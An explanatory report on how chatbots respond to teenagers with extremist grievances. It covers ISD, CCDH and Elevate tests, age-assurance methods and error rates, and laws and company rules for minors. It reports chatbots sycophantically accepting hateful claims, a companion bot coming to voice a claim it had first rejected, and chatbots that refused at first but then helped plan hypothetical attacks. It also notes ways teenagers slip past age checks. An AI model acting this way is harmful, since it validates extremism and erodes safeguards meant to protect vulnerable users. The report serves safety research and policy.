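Nine in ten of Arya's replies were high-risk, against one in 30 for the mainstream chatbots, but far more people use the mainstream ones. If ChatGPT, Gemini and the rest handle more than 27 times as many hateful conversations as Arya does, they will produce more high-risk replies in total. Dukić and colleagues cite the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, who argued in a 2023 report that mainstream models may pose a greater danger than chatbots purpose-built by extremists.

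### Sympathy and agreement

The ISD data allow a rough test of the idea that agreeing with a grievance is more dangerous than sympathising with the person who has it. The analysts recorded emotional validation (acknowledging the user's feelings) separately from uncritical validation (accepting the user's claims without challenge). ChatGPT acknowledged feelings in 43% of its replies, almost as often as Character.ai, but gave no high-risk replies. Emotional validation appeared in 39% of the replies that offered counterarguments and only 4% of those that encouraged the user to go further.

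Replies that accepted the user's claims averaged 2.6 for risk, compared with 1.2 for those that challenged him and gave him detailed guidance or sources of support. The companion chatbots Nomi and Replika accepted the claims in 49% and 43% of their replies, Gemini in 24%, and ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in 3% to 7%.

Replies that avoided the subject scored in between, with 1.9 for changing the topic and 1.6 for declining to continue. Some of these replies were absurd. When an analyst made an accusation about Jews and the war in Gaza, Replika thanked him for a pair of jeans. That reply would not encourage a boy who received it, but it would give him no reason to reconsider what he had written.

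The mainstream chatbots uncritically validated the user most often when the user was least committed. They did so in 25% of replies to the curious or aggrieved user, 14% of those to the convinced extremist and 20% of those to the user who wanted to act. Open hatred may be easier for a chatbot to recognise than a leading question. Average risk hardly changed across the three phases (1.8, 1.6 and 1.7), although the team had expected the chatbots to resist more firmly as the user became more dangerous. For teenagers, the first-phase figure may matter most, because many more of them are curious or resentful than are committed to a cause.

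### Longer conversations

Risk also rose within conversations. Excluding Arya, the average score on a five-point scale rose from 1.6 for the first reply to 2.1 for the tenth. The number of high-risk replies climbed from the fourth message onwards, apart from a dip at the eighth. An average of 2.1 is still low, but products differed widely. Claude's score did not change, while Grok's rose by 0.1, ChatGPT's by 0.3, Replika's by 0.8 and Nomi's by 1.5. In some conversations, Nomi flatly rejected an extremist claim at the start and made the same claim itself by the end. Nomi alone accounts for about a third of the average rise.

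Dukić and colleagues offer two explanations. A model's early objections may have less influence as the conversation gets longer and the user's own words fill more of the text from which the model produces its next reply. Or the model may be sycophantic, favouring whatever the user seems to want. Some of the rise may also come from the analysts' skill, because the study's design let them choose later messages in response to the chatbot's previous reply, and they pressed hardest where they saw it giving way. A real teenager would not follow a script of follow-up questions, but might keep going for months instead of ten messages.

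None of the ten chatbots suggested violence, and even Arya argued against it. The most common fault in the high-risk replies was endorsing or introducing a conspiracy theory, which 56% of them did, mostly those from Arya. Mainstream chatbots most often mishandled violence in the phase where the user wanted to act. Nine of their replies in that phase were vague about violence or treated it as a possible outcome.

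The ISD results seem to contradict *Killer Apps*, in which most chatbots helped most of the time, but the two tests made different demands. A chatbot that always condemns violence when asked for its view may still answer a factual question about a place or an object, because the question itself is not violent. DeepSeek's risk score in the ISD test was as low as ChatGPT's, yet both were among the eight chatbots that usually helped the boys CCDH invented for its test. Claude did best in both tests. For the other chatbots, responding well to hateful talk does little to predict how they will respond to a boy who is planning violence.

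### Who decides what counts as failure?

The scores in both tests depend on where the researchers drew the line, and people disagree about that. The Christchurch Call Foundation has tried to build this disagreement into its benchmark, Elevate, a standard set of conversations for comparing chatbots. The foundation grew out of the response to the 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which a gunman murdered 51 Muslim worshippers and streamed the killing on Facebook. In November, after the team had tested 11 chatbots with Elevate, Jankowicz interviewed the foundation's Mackenzie Rice for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (2026).

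Rice said earlier work had concentrated on whether AI could help a terrorist plan an attack, make a weapon or produce propaganda. Her team wanted to study the earlier stage when someone's motivation to cause harm is still forming. In their "exploration" scenarios, the user is looking for information, and the chatbot should recognise when to refuse or leave something out. In their "expression" scenarios, the user brings a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid escalating it into ideology. If a boy writes that his father lost his job to a migrant, the chatbot would presumably pass if it sympathised about the job and fail if it offered a theory about who secretly arranged the loss.

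In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice describe how the team built test conversations with another organisation, Digital Public Square. The opening messages drew on research into publicly available extremist material. A panel that included practitioners who work with people leaving violent movements checked that the messages were realistic. An AI simulation then plays the user and talks to the chatbot under test. The team planned to compare the verdicts of AI judges with those of human experts, and to treat the experts' verdicts as authoritative.

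With simulated users, researchers can easily run many long conversations and repeat them when a new model comes out, which would have been hard for ISD's two analysts. But the language model playing the troubled person may write more fluently and predictably than a real 14-year-old, who might type half a sentence, joke about a massacre and then ask for help with his homework.

A chatbot fails an Elevate scenario if most of the judges fail it. The team did not require unanimity because, Rice said, people disagree about what harm looks like once a conversation moves away from attack planning. Jankowicz objected that some users are venting and are not on a path to violence. Rice did not claim to have a test that identifies those users. She called the benchmark a first conversation about where the boundaries should lie, and expected to revise it.

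Majority voting gives a clear result but hides how much the judges disagreed. With five judges, a conversation that three would fail counts the same as one that all five would fail. The three-to-two cases are probably the closest to what an upset teenager would write, and a company deciding how its chatbot should answer that teenager would want to know how the judges split and why. Requiring all five to agree before failing a conversation would let a single tolerant judge excuse a reply that alarmed the other four.

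Elevate's focus on ideology and ISD's three topics both leave out young people who admire attackers without caring about any cause. *Killer Apps* included school shootings, but only as plans. None of the three projects set out to measure directly how a chatbot responds when a boy talks for weeks about his admiration for a particular killer, without bringing up politics or asking for help.

### Replies and their effects

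In all three projects, people or programs judged the chatbot's responses, but nobody measured how those responses affected readers, including teenagers. A score of 4 on ISD's scale stands for "meaningful escalation toward harm", but that is an expert's expectation. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is limited data linking such conversations to real-world action.

Bad replies could do more or less harm than expected. Viewing extremist material once has little measurable effect on most people, so one bad reply in ten may also do little. But a chatbot answers a particular person in private, and he can come back every evening, so a film clip shown in a laboratory is a poor comparison. Experts reasonably prefer replies that challenge a boy and suggest people he could talk to. It is unknown whether such replies change the mind of a boy who is already angry or send him to a chatbot that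 agrees with him.

### Newer models

The companies have since replaced the models that CCDH and ISD tested. Later tests, and one from about the same time as theirs, had mixed results, and most did not involve fictional minors.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) examined in February whether models would argue for something harmful, such as radicalisation, when a user asked them to. GPT and Claude had improved and almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without the researchers needing any trick to get round its safeguards. Gemini 3's comparatively poor result in ISD's tests was therefore probably not due to chance.

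In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tried to draw harmful content out of Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and Meta AI in long conversations between May and June 2026. The attempts covered the harms named in Canada's online safety law, and about one in three succeeded. The technical account of the same work, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*, reports success rates of 2% for Claude and 62% for Gemini. The rate for Meta AI was only 5%, because a separate filter blocks harmful requests before the model answers. In CCDH's test, Meta AI had helped the invented boys 97% of the time. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the 5% result fits Meta's assurance that it had taken steps, and it shows that a company can make a product safer without retraining the model. In a self-harm test involving a fictional 14-year-old, Gemini's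 app produced dangerous material in two of six attempts.

Tech Against Terrorism built a benchmark with hundreds of prompts that imitate people organising attacks. In the pilot, almost a third of the replies gave meaningful help, according to CTC Sentinel, a counter-terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point. By October the organisation had tested more than 130 systems, according to Kitson's *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (2026). CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that three in five of the systems failed. Few teenagers will have heard of many of these systems, so the figure does not mean that a teenager's chatbot has a 60% chance of failing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal programmes, tested only four leading chatbots. In November IBTimes UK's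 *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that all four initially refused but then supplied information for hypothetical attacks.

A refusal at the start of a conversation is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot will respond later, for current products as much as for the ones ISD tested. No single company's safeguards can fully prevent misuse either, because anyone with some technical skill can download an open model, remove its safeguards and run it privately.

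The most recent test of companion apps, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026), dealt with suicidal users. It placed Character.ai, Replika and Grok 4.3 in the most harmful group, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the middle, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in a clearly safer group. In ISD's conversations about hatred, an earlier version of Grok had been among the best, with a score of 1.3, and Character.ai had been the best of the companions. A chatbot that handles extremism well may therefore still handle despair badly. The New Zealand teenager who posted white supremacist threats alongside statements about wanting to die would have needed a chatbot that handled both well.

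## Can a service tell who is under 18, and would that reduce this risk?

A company can treat the New Zealand teenager differently from an adult only if it knows or guesses that he is a teenager. Telling children to stay away achieves little, since many under-13s use chatbots whose rules exclude them.

*Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (2026), a review of 85 publications, breaks age checks into four parts: the evidence, whatever evaluates it, the resulting claim about the person's age, and the decision that follows. When an adult appeals against ChatGPT's guess that he is a child, the evidence may be a selfie. An outside company's software evaluates it, the claim is that he is 18 or over, and the decision is to lift the restrictions on his account. If another service used the same software but shut out everyone who failed, the same error rate would do much more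 harm.

### Six kinds of age check

The simplest check is self-declaration, where the service asks for a date of birth or a ticked box and accepts the answer without verifying it. This collects almost no data, and a date of birth gives an exact age, but the check works only for children who answer honestly.

Checking an identity document takes more effort. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, software reads the date of birth, and the user often takes a live selfie for the software to compare with the photo on the document. The service receives either the birth date or only a yes or no on whether the user is old enough. The Age Assurance Technology Trial, a large test of such products funded by the Australian government, calls this age verification and describes it as the most direct method, with high assurance. It fails for people who have no document. A teenager can get round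 it by persuading an adult to do the check for him or by using an adult's account. OpenAI stops predicting an account holder's age once the holder has verified it, so a boy who borrows his older brother's verified account will probably get the adult chatbot.

A teenager can also get around a check that applies only in some countries by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes the connection appear to come from elsewhere. The teenager who murdered three girls in Southport, England, in 2024 used a VPN to get past age checks on knife sales.

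Face age estimation needs only a selfie or a short video. Developers train a model on photographs of people of known ages, the model estimates the age of a new face, and the service compares the estimate with its threshold. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) describes a version in which the provider then deletes the image. The software returns an estimated age or a yes or no, and does not need to identify the person. It fails for people who look older or younger than they are. A teenager can also put an older friend in front of the camera, or try to fool the software with a picture or a deepfake, which providers try to detect. The trial also examined products that analyse voices or hand movements, but these were less mature.

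When a service infers age from account behaviour, most users face no visible check. OpenAI announced the rollout of age prediction in ChatGPT on 20 January 2026, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). A model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals as how long the account has existed, the usual times of use, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation.

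If the model predicts that a user is under 18, the account stays open but moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which reduces exposure to graphic violence and violent role-play, among other things. An adult can appeal by sending a selfie, an identity document or both to Persona, an outside age-checking company. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction.

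OpenAI acknowledges that its predictions are imperfect, but neither document gives an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many teenagers the model misses. The model may mistake a teacher who spends her day on lesson plans for a pupil, and a new account has little history to judge from. A teenager might avoid detection by opening a second account or not talking about school. A 15-year-old who argues about politics, war and weapons late at night might also look more adult than one who asks for help with algebra. This is a guess, but if it is right, the method would be weakest for some of the teenagers who most need it.

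With parental confirmation, an adult proves their age, for example with an identity document, and then states the child's age or links the two accounts. US law already requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. The service has to rely on the parent's word, and a parent may overstate the child's age to end an argument. A child can also pose as their own parent with a second email address. The method does nothing for the many children whose parents don't know they have an account.

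The newest approach is for the phone's operating system to send apps the user's age range. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an article for the law firm ZwillGen, explains how this will work in California under the state's Digital Age Assurance Act. Operating systems must collect the user's age at account set-up. When someone downloads and opens an app, the developer must request an age signal, which gives one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range. The main attraction is that the chatbot company never handles identity documents or face scans. But a false age entered at set-up would give every app on the device a wrong signal, and a teenager can avoid the signal by opening the chatbot in a web browser.

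### Errors around the age of 18

Facial age estimation has the most detailed public error figures, mainly from the Australian trial and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 companies, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. Its face estimation part ran more than 27,000 tests, mostly on school pupils. The best products were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average, but an average error is a poor guide to how products perform close to an age threshold. The trial reported detailed results for a threshold of 16, the age below which Australia has barred children from holding social media accounts since December 2025. Across six providers, 73% of 15-year-olds passed as 16 or over, as did a quarter of the children under 13. The results would have been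 worse if the trial had not left out two providers for consistently poor performance.

It proposes a buffer, in which a service for adults might accept anyone whose estimated age is 21 or more, refuse anyone estimated at under 15, and ask everyone in between for further proof. NIST tests a similar policy that it calls Challenge 25, after shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated until August 2025) tested 33 algorithms on photographs taken in immigration offices. The table compares NIST's best and worst algorithms with the Australian figures.

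| Actual age | Passed as 16 or over, Australian trial | Judged 25 or over, NIST's best algorithm | Judged 25 or over, NIST's worst algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 59% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 15 | 73% | 0.5% | 34% |
| 16 | 86% | 0.8% | 44% |
| 17 | 91% | 1.9% | 52% |
| 18 | 98% | 3.0% | 59% |
| 19 | 94% | 5.7% | 66% |
| 20 | 96% | 10.2% | 72% |

The best algorithm lets through fewer than one in fifty 17-year-olds, but it also lets through only 3% of 18-year-olds, so the other 97% have to prove their age in some other way. The software distinguishes 17-year-olds from 30-year-olds well, but it can barely tell them from 18-year-olds. The choice of supplier also matters a lot, because the worst algorithm would let through half of 17-year-olds even with a seven-year buffer.

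Stricter age checks for teenagers also send more adults to a second check. With a challenge age of 25, and every age from 18 to 71 weighted equally, the best algorithm in NIST's tests sent 14% of adults to a second check. Another algorithm sent only 3.6%, but it judged 37% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over. If a chatbot's adult users are younger than this equal weighting assumes, a larger share of them would face a second check. Raising the challenge age to 28 reduced the share of 17-year-olds the best algorithm wrongly passed to 0.7%, but increased the share of adults sent to a second check to 19%.

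The most accurate systems are now improving slowly. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported a new lowest error for Challenge 25 of 1.7% in May 2026, compared with the earlier 1.9% on what appears to be the same measure.

Teenagers' selfies will probably produce worse results than office photographs, since the algorithms generally did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings. Hanaoka and colleagues also ran the algorithms on 1,991 daily self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, and the estimates typically differed by one to three years from one day to the next. If a service allows repeated attempts, a 17-year-old who fails one day may therefore pass the next. NIST did not test disguises or make-up.

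Most algorithms also overestimated the age of 17-year-old girls more often than that of boys. One judged 46% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or over, compared with 3% of 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. Girls would therefore be more likely than boys to lose a chatbot's protections for teenagers. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates the reliability of age estimation as low to medium.

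The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, objects that the trial's organisers appointed its only peer reviewer and that some people involved resigned in protest. These objections are a reason for caution about the trial's conclusion that age checks can be "private, robust and effective". They are a weaker reason to doubt the error table, because it does not make the industry look good.

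### 100,000 users and a check that is 90% accurate

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, 10,000 of them minors, and its age check is right 90% of the time for both minors and adults. The check flags 9,000 of the minors and misses 1,000. It also wrongly flags 9,000 of the 90,000 adults, so half of the 18,000 flagged accounts belong to adults.

This happens because of the base rate, the share of users who are minors. If only 3% of users were minors, the same check would catch 2,700 minors and flag 9,700 adults, so nearly four in five flagged accounts would belong to adults. The smaller the share of minors, the more adults a service will inconvenience for each minor it finds.

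An appeal helps wrongly flagged adults but also lets some minors reach the adult chatbot. Suppose all 18,000 flagged users in the first example send a selfie, every adult passes, and the software wrongly passes 5% of the minors. Another 450 minors then reach the adult chatbot, making 1,450 in all. In practice, many minors would not appeal, and those who did would tend to be the ones who most wanted the adult version.

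If the company requires less evidence to flag an account as a minor's, it will catch more minors but also wrongly flag more adults. The right balance depends on what happens to flagged accounts. For an adult, losing violent role-play until they verify their age with a selfie is a nuisance, but losing their account would be much more serious.

### What the law requires

California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It was part of a larger set of laws (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties apply from 1 July. Eichen and Leong explain that companies offering companion chatbots must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. The definition covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs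 and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so it probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. If the signal from a user's phone doesn't establish their age, companies must follow a standard that the state's attorney general was due to finalise by the end of 2026. Under the draft standard, companies may use face estimation, government identification or cryptographic proofs, but not self-declaration.

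New York's law, signed on 28 October 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars companies from offering twelve categories of "unsafe" features to minors or to anyone whose age they have not checked (Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*, 2026). One category is flattery or sycophancy (Popular AI, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, 2026). The law covers nearly any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation. It exempts a customer service bot, for example, only if the bot cannot respond on other subjects. Companies must offer several ways of checking age, at least one without government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

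Colorado also passed a law in 2026 requiring age estimation for publicly available conversational AI, and 12 states had some form of chatbot safety law by July. LaCasse describes the states as acting in place of the federal government. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification, but the main federal rule on children's online services is still the one on data from under-13s.

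In Britain, the Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines, pornography services and services where users encounter one another's content. A private conversation with a chatbot does not clearly fit any of these categories. In July 2026, Dukić and colleagues wrote that many standalone chatbots were still outside the Act's scope and urged the government to close the gap. A chatbot that searches the web, or lets users share characters they create, is more likely to be covered.

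*How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* (Kaun, 2026) describes a similar gap in EU law as of March 2026. Kaun works for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for the EU to close the gap. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, covered generative AI only as part of a very large platform or search engine. Article 28, on protecting minors, and the European Commission's guidelines on it did not cover standalone chatbots, because these do not spread information to the public. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates the underlying models. The Commission was considering whether to classify ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which would require OpenAI to assess and reduce its risks.

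Australia has gone further. In September 2025, its online safety regulator registered industry codes that aim to keep under-18s from sexual, violent and self-harm material, partly through age assurance. The codes take effect for AI companions in March 2026. Concern about extremism was not the main reason for any of these laws. When New York's governor presented hers, for example, she read from a letter by a mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

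### Objections from adults who want to be left alone

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, so linking a passport or a face to an account is more intrusive than showing a driving licence in a shop. Popular AI notes that adults in New York who want the restricted features may have to prove their age. Defenders of age checks reply that companies can keep identity documents separate from conversations. OpenAI holds the conversations but never receives the document, which goes to Persona, and Persona has no need to see the conversations. Cryptographic methods go further by confirming that someone is an adult without revealing anything else.

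That separation depends on every company maintaining it. Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible* reported that some providers in the Australian trial were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace a user's age checks. Predicting age from behaviour spares most people from showing documents, but it requires analysing how they use the service, including the subjects they discuss.

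Data collected for age checks can leak. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed the government identification photographs of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a security study of age checks on adult websites in four European countries, points out that such checks combine highly sensitive browsing with identity documents, biometric data or financial details. A breach could be worse if one company holds data from many services, and Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* lists Roblox, Substack and Reddit among Persona's other customers. The best protection is prompt deletion, which New York's law requires. Even if a passport photograph is kept for only seven days, a thief who is already inside the system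 has time to copy it.

Some adults cannot pass an age check because they lack a document or a camera, or because the software misjudges their age from their face. Offering several methods helps. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* considers age estimation more inclusive than document checks because nobody needs papers, but less inclusive for people whose gender, skin colour or facial deformity makes errors more likely. It also warns that a legal duty to check ages would encourage or even compel companies to analyse biometric data.

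The free speech objection to age checks has become somewhat weaker in the United States. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental, so the law did not need to pass the strictest constitutional test. The dissenters would have applied that test because the material is lawful for adults.

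The ruling shows that an age check is not unconstitutional in itself. The ruling is harder to extend to chatbots, since most of what they write is lawful for children too. A state that required age checks to keep teenagers from extremist or violent conversations would face a further obstacle in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the same court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to treat violence like obscenity. Courts have not yet settled how far a chatbot's output counts as protected speech.

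### What an age gate adds and what it can lose

An age check protects minors only if the chatbot then treats them differently. In *Killer Apps*, most chatbots helped users presented as 13-year-olds. A chatbot should refuse to help anyone plan a school shooting, so a company needs no age check for that. Knowing the user's age matters more for decisions such as whether to allow violent role-play or an AI girlfriend, or whether to message a parent.

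Safeguards limited to under-18s would also not address much of the danger. Most of the people arrested for terrorism-related offences in the EU in 2025 were over 18, as was Chail. Nothing in the research suggests that a grievance, or a friend who endorses it, becomes safe when someone turns 18.

Age checks may do more for the larger group of teenagers who are curious or resentful but have not committed to anything. These teenagers have little reason to evade a check, and the mainstream chatbots that ISD tested accepted users' claims without challenge most often at this stage. An age check could help by placing them in a teenage mode, if that mode challenged their claims more. No published study appears to have measured whether age checks reduce radicalisation or violence, so this is an inference from tests on invented users.

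A check that catches 90% of minors overall may be less likely to catch a determined teenager. Suppose again that 10 in every 100,000 teenagers will one day commit an attack, so the 10,000 minors in the example above would include one of them. His chance of being identified as a minor depends on how much he wants to use the adult chatbot and whether someone older, such as a brother, can help him pass the check.

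A teenager may also leave for another chatbot. In ISD's tests, 90% of replies from Gab's Arya were high-risk, compared with about 3% from mainstream chatbots. If a teenage mode halved the mainstream rate for those who stayed, the total number of high-risk replies would still rise once more than about 2% of the teenagers having such conversations moved to a chatbot like Arya. Even if the mode eliminated high-risk replies, the break-even point would be below 4%. Few of those who left would choose Arya, and some who did would have found it anyway. Moving to an ordinary companion app, where about 6% of replies were high-risk, would do much less damage. How many teenagers would move is unknown.

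This number probably depends on how strict the restrictions are. ChatGPT for Teens still allows homework help and ordinary questions, so most teenagers have a reason to stay, which an outright ban would remove. California's law may encourage bans, because a company that identifies and excludes minors avoids most of the law's duties, including risk assessments and independent audits. The company could then meet all its legal obligations while its former users talk to a service that doesn't comply with the law, or to an open model on a home computer.

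Both California and New York let companies avoid checking ages by giving everyone the stricter version. This option has considerable advantages as a safeguard against violence. Teenagers gain nothing by lying about their age, companies don't need to collect face scans or passports, and the protections also cover adults like Chail. But adults could lose some legitimate uses. A crime novelist, for instance, might lose the violent role-play she uses to draft a scene, though she would lose very little if the chatbot only stopped agreeing that real people deserve to be hurt.

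## How should a chatbot behave differently with a teenager?

Companies differ in how they treat users they have identified as teenagers. Some keep them on the service under stricter rules, while others block them from the riskiest features or the whole product.

### The companies' rules

Much of the public detail comes from OpenAI. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, already covered requests to harm other people when the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to putting teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships and trusted sources of help, neither condescending to teenagers nor treating them as adults, and being clear about what they can expect. The general rules still apply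 to teenagers.

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, applies these principles. Many of its new features concern schoolwork. For example, it nudges pupils who seem to want an assignment done for them towards a mode that works through the problem with questions. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI also promises stronger protection in conversations about self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities, and sexual or graphic content.

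The biggest difference is in role play. According to Fox News, OpenAI's under-18 rules for ChatGPT prohibit immersive romantic role play, first-person intimacy, and violent or sexual role play even when it is not graphic. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* says the romantic and sexual limits apply even if the teenager presents the request as fiction, history or education.

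Under the August update, ChatGPT should also avoid using romantic language with a teenager, encouraging emotional dependence, or implying that it has feelings or consciousness. It reminds teenagers that they are talking to an AI and prompts them to take breaks. When a conversation becomes risky, it should suggest contacting trusted people offline, and emergency services if the danger is imminent. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reported in 2025 that OpenAI planned to let parents who link their account to their child's switch off chat history and memory, which is what the chatbot retains from earlier chats.

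Extremism gets little attention in these rules for teenagers. The higher-risk topics that OpenAI named in December 2025 included self-harm, sexual role play, drugs, disordered eating and keeping secrets about unsafe behaviour, but neither hatred nor extremism. The August list added violence, which is also covered in the under-18 tests whose results OpenAI has begun to publish. A boy who wants to act out a massacre is therefore covered by a rule written for teenagers, while one who blames migrants for everything is probably covered only by rules that also apply to adults. OpenAI describes the principles as intended behaviour, so they are weak evidence of what the chatbot does.

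Character.AI went much further. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chat with its characters for under-18s by 25 November 2025, and until then would impose a daily limit that started at two hours and shrank. The change followed the suicide of a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to one of the characters. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes the replacement, visual stories in which the user chooses how the plot develops. Teenagers can also make videos and streams with characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. A teenager who is choosing a plot has little opportunity to confide a grievance to a character and have the character agree with it.

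Meta's 2025 measures, which it called temporary, mainly concerned sex and self-harm. The company said it would train its models not to flirt with minors and would block minors from custom chatbots that other users had built for sexual role play. It also deleted passages from its internal standards that permitted romantic interactions with children. Google lets teenagers use Gemini under stricter settings than adults get, and in 2025 it began extending access to younger children whose parents manage their accounts.

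Anthropic accepts only adults on its Claude app. In late 2025, Particle.news' *OpenAI Tightens Teen Rules for ChatGPT and Tests Age Prediction* reported that Anthropic was developing checks similar to OpenAI's for spotting minors. Claude did best in ISD's conversations about hatred and Gemini did worst of the mainstream general-purpose chatbots, yet a teenager who follows the rules can use Gemini but not the Claude app. ISD's analysts did not pose as minors, so their results don't show how well Gemini's teenage settings work.

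### Laws on how chatbots behave with minors

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the companion is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. It must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Adam's Law will add to these duties in 2027. New York's ban on flattery for minors is more relevant to radicalisation, because it could cover a chatbot that agrees with a hateful claim to please the user.

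When US senators proposed a ban on companion chatbots for minors, OpenAI gave lawmakers its own proposed standards, which Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) described as an attempt to get ahead of criticism. In a similar document for Europe, OpenAI asks lawmakers to require age-appropriate versions of chatbots and under-18 safety policies. OpenAI has many teenage users, so it has an obvious interest in safeguards over bans, but that doesn't invalidate the argument for keeping teenagers on a supervised service.

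Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, cannot itself extend the Online Safety Act to standalone chatbots not already covered, because government and Parliament decide its powers. Diciu reported for the radio station LBC that a government consultation on children's online safety covers the "emotionally dependent relationships" that young people may form with chatbots.

Rules about relationships with chatbots are hard to write. Tech Policy Press describes a British debate over the phrase "intimate functionality", and points to a standard on emulated empathy that the engineering body IEEE published in June 2026. Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) argues that British law covers what chatbots produce but ignores how their design makes users believe the chatbots care. Both the output and the design matter for radicalisation, because a boy will probably give more weight to a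 hateful opinion from something he regards as a friend.

### Refusing help and disputing hateful claims

Refusing to help with violence is the easiest choice to defend, since no user of any age needs that help. OpenAI's ban on violent role play for teenagers prevents them from getting around a refusal by asking for the same information as part of a story. CCDH tested refusals only with invented boys, but that matters less here than elsewhere, because a refusal works by withholding information, whatever a boy thinks of it.

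The effect of a chatbot disputing a dehumanising claim depends on how the reader reacts. The reason to dispute it is that, in studies of people of all ages, excusing wrongdoing is more closely linked to support for violence than grievance is. ISD's analysts also rated replies that challenged the user as much less risky than replies that accepted the user's claims.

There is less evidence for the advice to avoid contempt. Research on the Catalan terrorist cell describes young people as especially sensitive to rejection by their peers, and teenagers who feel fairly treated by the authorities tend to be slightly less radicalised. A chatbot is neither a peer nor an authority, so these findings may not apply directly, but it is still reasonable to expect that a teenager who feels scorned will stop reading. Large trials of chatbot persuasion have not settled the question for minors. For example,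 Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) describes two experiments involving 14,779 people, all adults.

### Flattery and simulated affection

*You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025) compares chatbots with the films and novels that have fed the delusions of a few killers. John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan, was obsessed with *Taxi Driver*, but the film was the same for everyone who watched it. A chatbot adapts its replies to the person writing, and one that remembers earlier chats can keep adapting for months. Allen cites research suggesting that agreeable chatbots may make users more extreme in their attitudes and more confident. He expects this to endanger mainly people who are already very vulnerable.

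Two cases involving minors are disputed or unproven. A 17-year-old in France, accused of using ChatGPT to prepare a jihadist attack, claims that the chatbot partly radicalised him, which could help his defence. A lawsuit in Texas alleges that a Character.AI chatbot suggested to another 17-year-old that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. According to Children of the Digital Age, a 2026 review by Kunst and colleagues treats AI as one possible influence on radicalisation, alongside repeated exposure to extreme ideas and the wish to belong.

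Affection and agreement are separate problems, and rules against one may not prevent the other. In ISD's test, ChatGPT often acknowledged users' feelings but rarely accepted their claims. Gemini, which is not a companion chatbot, accepted them far more often. OpenAI's ban on romantic language and emotional dependence would therefore do little to stop a chatbot from agreeing that a boy's classmates are vermin.

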